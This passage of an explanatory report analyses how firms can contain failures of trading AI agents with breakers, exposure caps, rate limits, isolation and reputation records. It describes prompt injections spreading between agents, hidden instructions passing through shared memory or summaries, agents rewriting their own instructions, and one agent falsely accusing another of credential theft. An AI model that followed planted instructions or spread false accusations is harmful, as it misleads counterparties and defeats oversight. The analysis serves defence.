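A supplier that charges 9 per cent too much adds 6 points per order and trips the breaker on the fifth. If its prices vary by only a point or two around the expected level, its total stays near zero. A supplier that learns this rule can still overcharge by 3 per cent indefinitely, so the method only limits the gain from cheating. A smaller allowance would reduce that gain further but cause more false trips.

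Random checks are harder to evade because there is no threshold to stay under. Suppose a buyer picks 5 per cent of its orders at random and has a person compare the quote, the invoice and the goods. A supplier that cheats on every order has a 64 per cent chance of facing at least one check within 20 orders. But the buyer has to pay for the person's time, and a supplier that rarely cheats may go a long time without being caught.

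### Identity and reputation

An agent that trips a breaker can return with an empty record if the breaker identifies it only by a name or key that its operator can replace. Under the earlier rule of four failures in a row, each new identity allows four bad deals before the breaker trips again. If each bad deal earns the offender $50, cheating is profitable whenever a new identity costs less than $200. The firm can make identities more expensive, for example by requiring a deposit or proof of company registration, or it can reduce what a newcomer can gain. Both measures also burden honest newcomers.

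Offenders who return under new names raise the base rate of offenders among newcomers. Suppose 50 honest agents join in a month, while the 4 offenders each return five times under new names. Offenders then make up 20 of the 70 newcomers, and about 97 per cent of the detector's alarms about newcomers are correct, compared with 16 per cent across the original 2,000 agents. A stricter breaker for newcomers would be reasonable, although the 50 honest ones would sometimes lose business because of the other 20.

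A persistent identity would tie an agent to the company responsible for it, so that its record would carry over when the company replaces the agent or starts a new one for every conversation. The means of doing this were still incomplete in 2026. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the missing pieces that other controls depend on. Shapira and colleagues note that NIST, the US standards agency, made identity a priority of the AI Agent Standards Initiative it announced in February.

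With persistent identities, firms could also share reputation records. A firm that calls its supplier once an hour needs ten hours to record ten failed calls, but 20 such customers pooling their results could record ten within half an hour. A shared record would also give a firm some history on a counterparty it has never dealt with.

But a shared record also spreads any mistakes in it. After the incident with the secret email, Ash published its own account on Moltbook, the social platform for agents. Another agent then put Ash on an "arrests" list for credential theft, saying Ash had accessed and deleted a researcher's password without authorisation. In fact, the researcher had asked for the deletion herself, the password was fictional, and the email still existed. The post with the list later disappeared. A firm that consulted the list would have had good reason to refuse Ash's business,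 and Ash's owner might never have learned why. A usable record would need to identify who made each report, include evidence from both sides of the transaction, and give the accused firm a way to dispute it.

In an SC Media commentary, two company founders propose that firms share accounts of agent failures in a common format, anonymously if necessary. They cite NASA's confidential system for reporting aviation incidents. Anonymity would make firms less reluctant to admit failures that could expose them to lawsuits. Other firms could use the reports to decide which weaknesses to test for. But a breaker could not use anonymous reports as a reputation record, because they would not identify the counterparty that failed.

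An accurate record of an agent's behavior can become outdated when the agent changes. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied could rewrite their own operating instructions during a conversation, and an operator can replace the underlying model overnight without changing the agent's name or credentials. Recent transactions should therefore count for more than old ones, and a counterparty that announces a major change to its agent should expect closer checks for a while. Large transactions should also count for more than small ones, because otherwise an agent could build a good reputation with a hundred honest $50 orders and then use it to get one dishonest $5,000 order accepted.

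## Limits that hold before anything is detected: bulkheads, exposure caps and rate limits

A firm can limit in advance how much it could lose to any agent, even if it can't tell a faulty agent from a sound one. Besides bulkheads and rate limits, it can use an exposure cap, which is the most money, data or authority it puts at risk with one counterparty at one time. None of these limits requires a judgement about the counterparty, so they work during the hours or days before anyone notices a problem. They also apply to honest counterparties, so a firm that sets them too low loses good business.

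### Sizing a bulkhead

Little's law, a result from queueing theory, gives the average number of requests in progress:

```
slots in use = arrival rate × time per request
```

Suppose a firm sends a supplier 40 requests a second and each takes 0.25 seconds. On average, 10 are in progress at once, so 10 slots are enough if the requests arrive evenly. If the supplier slows to 5 seconds per request, the same traffic needs 200 slots, and without a bulkhead it would take them from work for other counterparties. A bulkhead that limits this traffic to 15 slots prevents that. The supplier then completes three requests a second, and the firm immediately refuses the other 37.

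Requests rarely arrive evenly. Telephone engineers use Erlang's formula to decide how many lines to install. The formula also gives the share of requests a firm would refuse if they arrived at random and it turned them away whenever every slot was full. Even with a healthy supplier, a firm with 10 slots would refuse about 21 per cent of requests, compared with 3.6 per cent with 15 slots and 0.2 per cent with 20.

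The extra slots are idle most of the time. With 15 slots, more than five are empty on average. Ten suppliers, each with the same traffic, would need 150 slots in separate compartments, but a shared pool could achieve the same refusal rate with about 108, because one supplier's busy moments often coincide with another's quiet ones.

The waste is greater when traffic is light. If a firm has 300 suppliers and holds two three-hour negotiations a day with each, it has 75 negotiations in progress on average. Giving every supplier one slot takes 300 slots, and a second negotiation with the same supplier would still have to wait. Empty slots cost little if the firm pays its model provider only for what it uses. They are more wasteful if each one reserves stock, credit or the time of a person who approves orders.

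A firm can reduce the waste by promising more capacity than it has. Google's *Handling Overload*, a chapter of its book *Site Reliability Engineering*, gives an example in which a service with 10,000 processors allows Gmail and Calendar 4,000 each, Android 3,000 and Google+ 2,000, a total of 13,000. The service's owner relies on the customers not all reaching their limits at once. That is reasonable if their busy periods are unrelated, but the limits no longer protect customers from one another if one event makes many of them busy together.

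### Shuffle sharding

When a firm has too many counterparties to give each one its own workers, it can give each a different combination of shared workers. AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* explains the method with eight workers, which could be servers or queues. If all eight serve every customer, a customer whose requests crash a worker can crash each in turn, and the whole service fails. If the operator divides the workers into four fixed pairs, the same customer crashes only one pair, which cuts off a quarter of the customers.

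In shuffle sharding, the operator assigns customers to any two of the eight workers, which gives 28 possible pairs:

- One pair is the same as the offender's, so customers on it lose both workers.
- Twelve pairs share one worker with the offender's, so customers on them keep the other.
- Fifteen pairs share none.

If customers are spread evenly over the pairs, only 1 in 28 loses all service, compared with 1 in 4 for fixed pairs. This requires customers in the twelve overlapping pairs to resend failed requests to their other worker. Each of the six surviving workers then handles about 29 per cent more traffic, so the operator still needs spare capacity. Several offenders at once weaken the protection. Two offenders on pairs with no worker in common take down four workers, and customers on 6 of the 28 pairs lose all service.

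Having more servers makes it much easier to limit how many any two customers share. AWS's Route 53, which translates internet names into addresses, assigns each customer's domain to four of 2,048 virtual servers. This allows about 730 billion combinations, so AWS can ensure that no two domains share more than two servers. One company runs all of these servers, but the method would also suit a firm that receives requests from thousands of other firms' agents, because it doesn't require their cooperation.

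### Separate memory, credentials and budgets

Dividing workers contains overload, but an agent can also carry information or instructions between counterparties. A language model can draw on anything in its context, the text it is given before it answers. Suppose a purchasing agent negotiates with suppliers A and B in the same context, and B has offered $41 a unit. If A's agent asks what others charge, the purchasing agent may tell it. An instruction to keep quotes secret makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. If a separate copy of the agent handles each supplier, the copy that talks to A never receives B's quote, so no message from A can extract it.

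The same reasoning extends to everything else an agent uses when it deals with a counterparty:

| Separate for each counterparty | What this prevents |
|---|---|
| Context | Telling one firm another's prices or plans |
| Long-term memory | A false or hostile note from one firm affecting dealings with others |
| Credentials | Using access meant for one firm's orders to reach another's |
| Budget | Spending more than that firm's share |
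| Permissions | Actions the relationship never needs, such as changing bank details |

Memory deserves particular care because its effects last. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on attacks against agents, describes shared memory as a high-risk surface. An attacker can plant an entry that causes a leak much later, and the damage is much harder to undo when several agents use the same memory than when only one does. The survey suggests that partitioning memory and separating privileges may be more durable than filtering messages alone, but this is based on a reading of the literature, not a measured comparison. It also covers agents that delegate, debate and share memory, whereas the agents of trading firms mostly exchange offers and orders.

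Some information has to cross between compartments, since the firm must compare A's quote with B's. It is safest to send this information as numbers in fixed fields, such as price, quantity and delivery date, because these fields can't contain a command, although their values may be wrong. A free-text summary can carry hidden instructions from one compartment to the next, and Jing and colleagues cite work in which one compromised agent passed malicious instructions to others in this way.

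Separation makes bargaining harder because the copy that negotiates with A can't mention that someone else is cheaper. The firm could give that copy a target price based on B's quote, but A's agent might then infer something about the quote from how the copy bargains.

### Token buckets

*Rethinking HTTP API Rate Limiting* (2025) lists what a provider must decide when setting a rate limit: how much of the service each request uses, at what level and over what period to count, and how to handle the excess. A firm that counts by agent gives a counterparty with 50 agents 50 separate allowances, so it also needs a limit on the counterparty as a whole. Google found that requests per second was often a poor measure of load, because requests use different amounts of computing resources and those amounts can change suddenly with a new software version. It usually counts processor time instead. For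 agents, a firm can better measure load by the amount of text the model has to process, and possible loss by the value of orders.

The usual method is a token bucket. The bucket holds up to a fixed number of permits, called tokens (unrelated to a language model's tokens), and refills at a steady rate. Each request removes one or more tokens. Heroku (2020), which hosts web applications, gives each account a pool of at most 4,500 tokens, and each call to its programming interface removes one.

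For orders, each token can stand for a dollar:

```
when an order of value V arrives:
    balance = min(BURST, balance + RATE × time since last update)
    if V <= balance: balance = balance - V; accept the order
    else: refuse it or hold it for a person
```

An agent can spend only what was in the bucket at the start plus what flows in afterwards, so the total value of its orders over any period is at most burst + rate × time. With a burst of $10,000 and a rate of $500 a minute, an agent that goes wrong and is stopped after 12 minutes can place orders worth at most $10,000 + $500 × 12 = $16,000.

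The bucket needs no detector, but the loss depends on how long the agent runs before someone stops it. An agent that fails at the start of an eight-hour night could order $250,000. The firm can add a second, slower bucket that holds $30,000 and refills at $2,000 an hour, and accept an order only if both buckets have room. It can also cap the value of orders that it has paid for but not yet received, at $40,000 for example. The last row of the table uses 108 hours, about the length of the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face:

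| Time until the agent is stopped | One bucket | Two buckets | Two buckets and exposure cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | $16,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| 8 hours | $250,000 | $46,000 | $40,000 |
| 108 hours | $3.25 million | $246,000 | $40,000 |

The last column assumes that the goods never arrive, so the firm never frees any room under the cap. If the supplier delivers but overcharges, each delivery makes room for another bad order, and the losses continue. An exposure cap therefore works best when the firm checks the price and quality of what it received before it frees room under the cap.

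Little's law also helps to set the cap. The average value outstanding is the value ordered per day multiplied by the days until delivery. A firm that pays for $2,000 of goods a day and waits 30 days for them has $60,000 at risk on average, so a cap of $40,000 would block a third of its normal trade. The firm could raise the cap or pay more of the price on delivery.

Data and authority need caps in their own units. An agent that answers delivery questions might be allowed to read the records of at most 20 orders a day, and only orders from the counterparty that is asking. Even one record can be too many if it contains a password or a trade secret, so some information should have a cap of zero.

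A counterparty that reaches its limit should still be able to send cancellations and corrections, as it should when a breaker has tripped. At Google, each request carries one of four levels of importance. When a customer uses up its allowance, the service refuses requests at one level only if it is already refusing all requests at lower levels. Between firms, the receiver should assign the levels, because a sender gains by giving all its requests the highest level.

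### Gradual throttling

Refusing requests also uses resources. Google warns that a service can become overloaded even when it spends most of its processor time on refusals. A refusal uses even more resources if a language model has to read the message first, so ordinary software should check the limits before the message reaches the model.

Google therefore has the sender hold back some requests itself. Each client counts the requests that its own program attempted in the last two minutes and those that the service accepted. It then drops new requests at random, with a probability that Apache Beam, an open-source data-processing system, writes out in its code:

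```
p = max(0, (requests - K × accepts) / (requests + 1))
```

Suppose an agent attempts 100 requests a second and the supplier can accept only 20. Without throttling, the supplier refuses 80 a second. With K = 2, which Google generally prefers, p settles at about (100 − 40) / 100, or 60 per cent. The agent sends 40 requests a second, and the supplier accepts 20 and refuses 20. With K = 1.1, the agent sends 22 a second and the supplier refuses only two, but the agent takes longer to notice when the supplier can accept more.

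Unlike a breaker, this method reduces traffic in proportion to the severity of the problem. If the supplier accepts half of the requests, a client with K = 2 still sends them all, whereas a breaker with a 50 per cent threshold would trip. If the supplier accepts nothing, the 1 in the denominator still lets an occasional request through, about one every two minutes at 12,000 attempts in two minutes. These requests test whether the supplier has recovered, so the method doesn't need a separate half-open state.

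Google reports that client-side throttling works well in practice and keeps request rates stable. Each client uses only its own request counts, so two firms could use the method without sharing data. But Google runs both the clients and the services, so it can require every client to throttle. A supplier can't rely on a customer's agent to throttle itself, so it needs a token bucket to limit agents that don't. Google also notes that throttling may not work well for clients that send requests only sporadically. A client that sends one request an hour usually has no earlier requests to count in the two-minute window.

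Throttling also can't replace limits that hold before anything is detected, because it reacts only to refusals. If a supplier's agent accepts every order and fills none, the number of accepts equals the number of requests and p stays at zero.

### Credit limits between banks

Banks have capped their exposure to one another for decades. Shen (1997), in *Settlement Risk in Large-Value Payments Systems*, describes how the caps worked in CHIPS, a private American network that then handled more than $1.2 trillion a day for about 100 banks. CHIPS recorded payment orders during the day, and the banks settled only the net amounts in the evening. A bank that accepted a payment at noon was therefore lending to the sender until the evening, and would be exposed if the sender failed before then.

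Each bank set a bilateral credit limit for every other bank, which capped the net amount it would accept from that bank. Suppose Bank A sets a limit of $40 million for Bank B. B has sent A $80 million today and A has sent B $50 million, so A's exposure is $30 million and B can send another $10 million. If A then pays B $20 million, B can send up to $30 million. Payments in each direction can therefore be much larger than the limit, as long as they roughly balance. Firms whose agents buy from and sell to each other could also use net limits, provided their contract lets them offset one debt against the other if either firm fails.

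CHIPS also gave banks a reason to set their limits carefully. If a bank failed, the others shared the loss according to the limits they had granted it, and a bank that granted larger limits had to post more collateral.

Banque de France's *Large-value deferred net settlement systems* (2018) describes later systems that used bilateral limits differently. In part of Canada's LVTS, a bank could set its limit for another at zero, and the system then stopped payments that would breach it. EURO1, which had 51 member banks, added up the limits that a bank received from all the others. The total determined how much that bank could owe the system as a whole, up to €500 million. A bank that distrusted another could lower its limit for that bank, which reduced the total and its own share of any loss, but it couldn't block the other's payments.

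By 2018, CHIPS relied on prepayment. Each bank deposited money at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York before it could send payments, and its balance could never fall below zero. Agents could do the same with money held by a neutral third party, which would pay the supplier only after delivery. EURO1 combines limits and prepayment. A bank that has reached its limit can pay in funds to regain room, according to *Liquidity efficiency*, a page by the system's operator, EBA CLEARING. Likewise, when a customer's agent reaches its limit, a firm could ask it to pay in advance instead of refusing the order.

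These systems had advantages that most firms with agents lack. A central operator checked every payment against the limits, and only vetted banks could join. EURO1 required each member to have at least €1.25 billion of its own funds. A marketplace for agents could run similar checks on its members, but nobody can do so in open environments.

### One agent facing many firms

Limits that each firm sets alone don't cap the total loss one agent can cause across firms. If a rogue agent deals with k firms that each have the same loss cap, the total loss can reach k times that cap. With the limits in the earlier example, an agent that defrauds 200 firms for 12 minutes can take $16,000 from each, or $3.2 million in total, even though every firm's limit works as intended.

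In Shen's invented example of how a payment system deals with this, Dates Bank belongs to a system with 100 other banks. Half of them grant it a credit limit of $20 million and half grant $10 million, so those limits alone would let it owe $1.5 billion. The system caps its total debt at 5 per cent of that sum, or $75 million. Dates can still borrow up to the full limit from any one bank, but not from all of them at once.

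Whoever enforces such a cap must be able to add up the positions. The agent's own operator can do this most easily, by giving the agent a single budget for all its dealings. That protects other firms from an agent that goes wrong by accident, but not from a dishonest operator or an attacker who also controls the budget. A marketplace can enforce a total only for trades on its own platform, so an agent that uses four marketplaces has four separate totals.

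The problem also exists within one firm. A firm with 300 counterparties and a cap of $16,000 for each could lose $4.8 million if all of them failed together. It can add an overall cap of, say, $500,000, but then the counterparties are no longer isolated from each other. Once 31 bad counterparties have each used their full $16,000, only $4,000 is left for the other 269. The firm might reserve part of the overall cap for long-standing partners, or have a person decide whether to raise it.

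### What lies beneath every compartment

Separate compartments often depend on the same supplier. A firm may give each of its 300 counterparties its own context, credentials and budget but send all the work to one language-model provider through one account. If the provider limits how much text the account can process per minute, one counterparty that sends very long contracts can use up the allowance and stall the other 299 conversations. The firm can prevent this by dividing the allowance among counterparties or opening separate accounts, but neither remedy helps if the provider itself fails.

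In *Looking Forward*, a book chapter on the reliability of AI agents, Xing and Lin (2025) arrange an agent system in eleven layers, from hardware and power at the bottom to the agents at the top. They argue that failures are more likely to spread upwards than downwards, because upper layers depend on lower ones. The chapter sets out open research problems and doesn't measure how often such failures occur.

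A shared layer can greatly increase the time that two suppliers are down together. Suppose a firm can buy from either of two suppliers, and each is unavailable 1 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down together for about 53 minutes a year. If half of each supplier's downtime comes from a cloud service that they both use, they are down together for at least 44 hours a year. The firm might still believe that either could stand in for the other, because it has separate contracts and separate compartments for them.

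A shared model can also make many counterparties' agents wrong at the same time while they all keep running. If an update to the model causes agents to misread a common delivery term, bulkheads don't help, because the agents use no more resources than usual. Exposure caps still limit what the firm can lose to each counterparty, but the firm may lose that amount to many counterparties at once. The update may also cause many firms' breakers to trip together.

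Xing and Lin recommend mapping the dependencies between layers. A firm can do this for its own systems and ask each counterparty to name its model provider, cloud and marketplace. It can then also cap its total exposure to each provider, cloud and marketplace. If counterparties that rely on one model account for $900,000 of possible losses and the firm could survive losing only $300,000, it can reduce their individual limits or move some trade to firms that use another model. Counterparties' answers may be incomplete, since they may not know what their own suppliers depend on.

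## When local cuts stop a failure from spreading

Exposure caps limit what a firm can lose to a faulty counterparty, but they don't stop the firm from passing the fault on. If a supplier's agent sends a false stock figure, a distributor's agent may repeat it to its own customers, whose agents may repeat it to theirs. Breakers can stop this spread without anyone coordinating them, if enough of them trip before the harm passes to the next firm.

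### A race on every link

Suppose every firm trades with c others, and one firm's agents start sending out something harmful. Each of that firm's counterparties has a circuit breaker on its link to the firm. On each link, either the harm crosses first or the breaker trips first.

If harm crosses a link at an average rate β and a breaker trips at an average rate δ, both at random moments, the chance that the harm crosses before the breaker trips is β / (β + δ). For example, if on average harm takes 10 minutes to cross and the breaker takes 5 minutes to trip, β is 0.1 per minute and δ is 0.2 per minute, so the harm crosses first a third of the time.

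A firm that caught the fault from one counterparty has c − 1 other links through which to pass it on. The average number of firms it affects in turn is:

```
spread = (c - 1) × β / (β + δ)
```

If the spread is below 1, each round of newly affected firms is smaller on average than the last, and the failure dies out. That requires (c − 1)β to be less than β + δ, which simplifies to:

```
δ > (c - 2) × β
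```

If each firm has 5 links and a failure crosses a link once every 10 minutes, the trip rate δ must exceed 0.3 per minute to stop the failure from spreading, so the mean time to trip must be under 3 minutes 20 seconds. With 10 links per firm, it must be under 75 seconds.

Staying just inside the limit still leaves a lot of damage. The table assumes a very large network with five links per firm and one crossing every 10 minutes. Its counts include the first firm, which can pass the harm on through all five of its links.

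| Mean time to trip | Chance that harm crosses a link | Spread | Outcome of one initial failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 9% | 0.36 | 1.7 firms affected on average |
| 2 minutes | 17% | 0.67 | 3.5 firms affected on average |
| 3 minutes | 23% | 0.92 | 16 firms affected on average |
| 5 minutes | 33% | 1.33 | 65% chance of an outbreak that keeps growing |
| 10 minutes | 50% | 2.00 | 95% chance of an outbreak that keeps growing |

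Cutting the breakers' mean trip time from three minutes to two saves about 12 firms, and cutting it further to one minute saves about two more. Even with a five-minute mean, about a third of failures die out by luck before they spread far.

These figures assume that trip times vary at random. A breaker with a fixed delay needs to trip in under 2 minutes 53 seconds, because it never has the very short delays that stop the most harm. The formula also assumes that an affected firm never repairs itself, which makes it somewhat pessimistic.

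Breakers must also trip independently of one another. Suppose nine faults in ten trip breakers after a minute on average, and no breaker recognises the tenth. The unrecognised fault reaches every counterparty of every firm it affects, even though the spread averaged over all faults is 0.73, which looks safe. This could easily happen among firms that buy their detectors from the same supplier.

The formula assumes that the network has few loops, meaning that a firm's counterparties rarely trade with one another. Where they do, some of the harm reaches firms it has already affected, so the formula overstates the spread. The formula can also understate the spread if an agent that would doubt a claim from one counterparty believes it after hearing it from two.

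The assumption that every firm has the same number of links is probably the least realistic. Suppose 90 firms have 3 links each and 10 firms have 23. The average is still 5, but a fault is more likely to reach a firm with many links. A firm that the fault reaches has 11.2 other links on average instead of 4, so the mean trip time has to be under 59 seconds. Breakers that are fast enough in an even network can therefore be too slow in one with a few marketplaces or large distributors.

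### Breakers that count failures

Many breakers trip after a certain number of failures rather than after a certain time. For these, the speed of the traffic doesn't affect whether the breaker trips before the failure spreads, because both depend on the same messages. When a supplier sends one message a day, its failure spreads to customers slowly, but their breakers also take longer to trip.

Suppose each bad message has a 20 per cent chance of taking hold, which means the receiving firm's agents start passing the harm on. If the breaker trips only after three bad messages, the chance that at least one takes hold is 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8 per cent. A firm with 5 links can pass the failure along 4 of them, since it arrived on the fifth. Each affected firm therefore affects 4 × 0.488 = 1.95 others on average, and the failure grows. If the breaker trips on the first bad message, the average falls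 to 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, and the failure dies out.

| Bad messages needed to trip | Chance that harm gets through | Spread with 5 links |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 36% | 1.44 |
| 3 | 49% | 1.95 |
| 4 | 59% | 2.36 |

This conflicts with the earlier advice on false trips. Tripping after four failures in a row was a good compromise for a firm with little traffic, but here it lets most of the harm through. A firm can ease the conflict by setting different thresholds for different signs. It can wait for several timeouts, which are common and rarely spread, but trip the breaker on the first forged identity or invented document.

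A firm can also make each bad message less likely to take hold, for example by accepting prices and quantities only in fixed fields, not free text. If the chance of this per message falls below about 9 per cent, even a breaker that trips only after three bad messages keeps the spread under 1.

The table assumes that the breaker recognises every bad message, which no detector does. If the breaker trips on the first bad message it recognises, it must recognise more than three-quarters of them to keep the spread below 1. If it recognises only half, the spread is 1.33.

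### How far a planted instruction could travel

The same arithmetic applies when an attacker plants instructions that agents follow and pass on. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, multiply the fan-out, the number of agents that read each message, by the chance that a reader follows the instruction and passes it on. If the product is above 1, a single compromised agent can start an outbreak. This result comes from a calculation, not an experiment, and like the formula above, it assumes independent steps and few loops.

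Wang and Saxena estimate the chance that a reader passes an attack on from published success rates of attacks on language models. Claude Opus 4.6, since superseded, was the most resistant model in one set of tests and followed planted instructions 10.7 per cent of the time. At that rate, an outbreak becomes possible with ten readers per message, and its probability rises from 14 per cent with ten readers to 85 per cent with 20. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed 29.6 per cent of the instructions, so an outbreak becomes possible with four readers and has a probability of 97 per cent with ten. These figures are upper limits, because the tests counted all agents that obeyed an instruction, and some of them would not have passed it on.

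The model doesn't include circuit breakers. With 20 readers and a 10.7 per cent success rate, each compromised agent compromises an average of 2.14 others, so breakers would have to stop about 53 per cent of those transmissions to bring the number below 1. At the Gemini rate, they would have to stop 83 per cent.

Spread depends on the product of how easily agents are fooled and how many agents each message reaches, so a firm that makes its agents ten times harder to fool gains nothing if its messages also reach ten times as many agents. A quote that one supplier sends to one customer has a small fan-out. A post on a marketplace's public board reaches every agent there, and each reader's breaker has to trip in time to stop it. The marketplace could delay or remove the post for all of them.

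### Cutting after a message has been read

A breaker stops future messages, but it can't make an agent forget one it has already read. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this matters. Its system, also called Airlock, logs what each agent reads. When an alert names a faulty record, Airlock finds every agent that read it, directly or through another agent's output, and blocks the actions those agents were about to take.

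In the main test, language-model agents prepared three meeting rooms and a lobby from a shared calendar, switching real lamps and posting announcements. The researchers corrupted one booking and, 20 seconds after an agent read it, told Airlock which record was faulty. They scored 161 runs, including some without a fault for comparison, on six deployments: two locally run models, three commercial ones, and a mixture.

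In every run with a fault, the model that read the false booking acted on it, so the fault took hold 100 per cent of the time, not the 20 per cent assumed above. This is understandable because an agent has little reason to doubt its own organisation's calendar. It might be more suspicious of a counterparty's message, but the test doesn't show how much more.

The agents carried out a total of 135 wrong actions after the alert in the runs without containment, and none in the runs with Airlock. Airlock's blocks were usually confirmed within about half a second. Its simpler setting pauses every agent the fault has reached. When the fault began with the main planning agent, this left a separate assistant unable to answer any of six user questions. The more selective setting blocked only lamp commands and announcements, and the assistant answered five of the six correctly.

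A further set of tests used scripted workers instead of language models and compared Airlock with simpler cuts. A run counted as clean if no wrong action followed the alert. "Healthy work kept" is the median share of threatened but unaffected work that survived without being redone.

| Response to the alert | Clean runs out of 54 | Healthy work kept |
|---|---|---|
| Cut only the faulty agent's outgoing links | 12 | 100% |
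| Stop every task that could depend on it | 54 | 38% |
| Airlock, pausing every affected agent | 54 | 83% |
| Airlock, selective setting | 54 | 100% |

Cutting the faulty agent's links is the closest of these to an ordinary circuit breaker, and it failed in 42 of 54 runs because other agents had already read the faulty output and were still acting on it. The researchers also tested the timing of a block in a scripted smart-home service. No wrong lamp commands followed when they blocked a faulty schedule before the assistant read it, and all 45 of the assistant's answers were correct. When they blocked it 15 seconds after the assistant had begun work, 13 wrong commands followed per run, the same number as with no block.

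One operator ran everything in these tests. A central coordinator received the logs of every agent and could block any of them on any machine. The coordinator also needed an alert, and in most of the tests the researchers supplied one that named the true source, so the results show what a cut can do after a correct diagnosis. In a separate test, Airlock caught 35 of 36 faults by itself, but those faults were agents exceeding their authority or time limits, which are far easier to detect than a false booking.

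A firm usually sees a symptom, such as an odd order, and has to guess where it began. Zhan and colleagues tested this situation in 36 runs by reporting only a faulty result. Airlock started from the agent that had produced the result, but the real source was always one step further back. Starting at the wrong agent still stopped the failure from spreading in 27 runs, because all the remaining damage lay downstream of the symptom. In the other nine, the source had also fed other branches, where wrong actions continued.

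Airlock also acted too late to stop the spread when its own logs were delayed. In a test with 63 agents, the logs typically took 30 to 90 seconds to reach the coordinator, and only one of 22 runs was clean.

A firm could still use the method among its own agents. If it records which of them read each counterparty's messages, a tripped breaker can also hold the orders and replies those agents have prepared. The firm can't trace a message after its agents pass it to another firm, but it can warn that firm what to look for.

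### Blocking everything downstream

Another approach is to stop every agent that depends on a failed one, without checking whether the fault has reached it. *Recursive Governance* (Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes this for a bank's agents. When one fails a test, the bank's inventory system blocks all agents that use the failed agent's output, directly or through other agents.

Their example has 17 agents joined by 15 dependencies. They forced an agent that executes trades to fail, and the rule blocked six others, all of which had passed their own tests. The remaining ten kept running. One of the six blocked agents sends alerts about breached trading limits. One of its two data sources was still sound, but the rule blocked it because of the other.

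The simulation made no calls to language models, and the inventory belongs to a single institution. The simulation shows how much work such a rule stops, which depends heavily on where the failure begins. According to the example's list of dependencies, a failure at one of the other three agents at the same level would have blocked only three or four agents. The simulation can't show that blocking contains a real failure, because the rule stops exactly the agents downstream, whether or not harm would have reached them.

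Separate firms could reproduce this rule without a shared inventory. Each would cut off any supplier that had failed or been cut off itself, and the blocks would move down the supply chain one firm at a time. That is tolerable when dependencies run one way and soon end, as they do in the example, but trading networks often have loops. A parts maker may buy software from a firm that uses a logistics company, which in turn buys the parts maker's parts. If every firm depends on every other through such chains, one failure would block them all, including firms the fault would never have reached. A breaker that trips only on a counterparty's own behaviour avoids this, but it cannot trip until the harm arrives.

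### Halting in a simulated market

Some failures spread even when no agent is faulty. When a falling share price leads one agent to sell, its sale lowers the price further, and other agents sell in response. Wang and Saxena point out that isolating compromised agents can't stop this, because the agents that spread the fall are reacting normally to the falling price. A firm can still stop its own agent from adding to the fall.

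They tested this in a simulated market. First they asked three language models what to do with 300 shares in various situations, such as a falling price or a false, unsourced report that the company was under investigation. Then they used the answers to control as many as 800 simulated agents, each trading for one investor. With 400 agents, the false report caused a crash in every run, and the price fell by 9.5 to 9.6 per cent on average.

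Wang and Saxena then added two controls that work without waiting for a model to decide. One freezes the agents' new orders for ten minutes after a sharp fall within a minute. The other limits each agent's holding and stops it from trading once it has lost 3 per cent. The table gives the average largest fall with 400 agents that decide as the DeepSeek model did. The crash in the last column begins with a large sale that doesn't come from the agents.

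| Control | False report | Crash from outside |
|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| Agents, no controls | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Freeze after a sharp fall | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| Loss and position limits | 3.6% | 9.2% |

Both controls stopped the agents from deepening the outside crash. The loss limit was weaker against the false report because the agents had placed their orders before any of them lost money.

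The outcome depended heavily on what agents did when they reached their limit. In another test, agents that had lost 3 per cent sold their shares instead of halting. The price then fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, as each round of sales pushed more agents past the limit. A breaker between firms could do similar damage if it cancelled every outstanding order when it tripped, because suppliers would suddenly lose trade.

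The agents' own controls caught a failure that a model of American exchanges' central trading pause missed. After the false report, the pause didn't start once in 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents. It compares the price with an average over the previous five minutes, and the agents' sales were spread over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price. However, the freeze also caused false trips. In an hour without any shock, it halted 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times.

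The market was one program, and all its agents followed the same rules and saw the same price. The halts worked partly because the market also contained traders who kept buying whenever the price fell below its true value, no matter how many agents had halted.

None of these tests involved several independent operators, each with its own breaker and access only to its own records. Wang and Saxena also report finding no study that measures how much a compromised language-model agent moves a market where other such agents trade.

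### A bank that can receive but not pay

Banks provide a real case of independent firms cutting off a partner in trouble. In Britain, the largest transfers between banks go through a payment system called CHAPS, which settles each payment separately and at once, in money that the banks hold at the Bank of England. Holding enough there to cover a whole day's payments would be expensive, so each bank uses the money that others have just paid it to make its own payments.

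A technical fault can leave a bank able to receive payments but unable to send them, so money builds up in its account. Suppose five banks start the day with £60 million each, and each pays every other bank £10 million an hour. Each bank sends and receives £40 million an hour, so its balance stays level.

Now the fifth bank's sending system fails. The other four still pay out £40 million an hour but receive only £30 million, so each loses £10 million an hour. After six hours they have nothing left, and the fifth bank holds all £300 million but can't send any of it. The other four can no longer pay even each other, although their own systems never failed.

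If the other banks stop paying the fifth bank after half an hour, each has lost only £5 million. Each then sends the others £30 million an hour and receives the same amount from them, which it can keep up for the rest of the day. Their payments to the fifth bank wait until it has fixed its system.

The economists Merrouche and Schanz studied outages of this kind in the UK and found that banks stop paying the bank with the technical fault. No central authority has to order this, because each bank protects its own balance by stopping. The money it keeps remains available to pay other banks, so acting in its own interest also helps the system. But the two interests can conflict if nervous banks also withhold payments to healthy banks, which rely on incoming payments to make their own.

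The cut also suits the fault unusually well. An outage is easy to recognise because the expected payments stop arriving. Holding back a payment is reversible, and the bank still owes the money. The harm builds gradually. In the example, a bank that takes an hour to react loses £10 million of its £60 million, whereas an agent that reads a false message may act on it within seconds.

Firms whose agents pay in advance could face the same drain. If a supplier's agent keeps accepting prepayments while its ordering system is down, a customer that needs to resell the goods to pay its other suppliers will run short of cash. A breaker that stops new prepayments when deliveries stop would keep that money available for suppliers that can still deliver.

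## Where the refused work goes

When banks stop paying a bank that can't send money, the payments can wait until it fixes its system, but much of the work that firms' agents do can't wait as easily. A tripped breaker stops a firm's requests, but the customers behind them still want what they asked for. The firm can drop the work, queue it, retry it or send it to a substitute.

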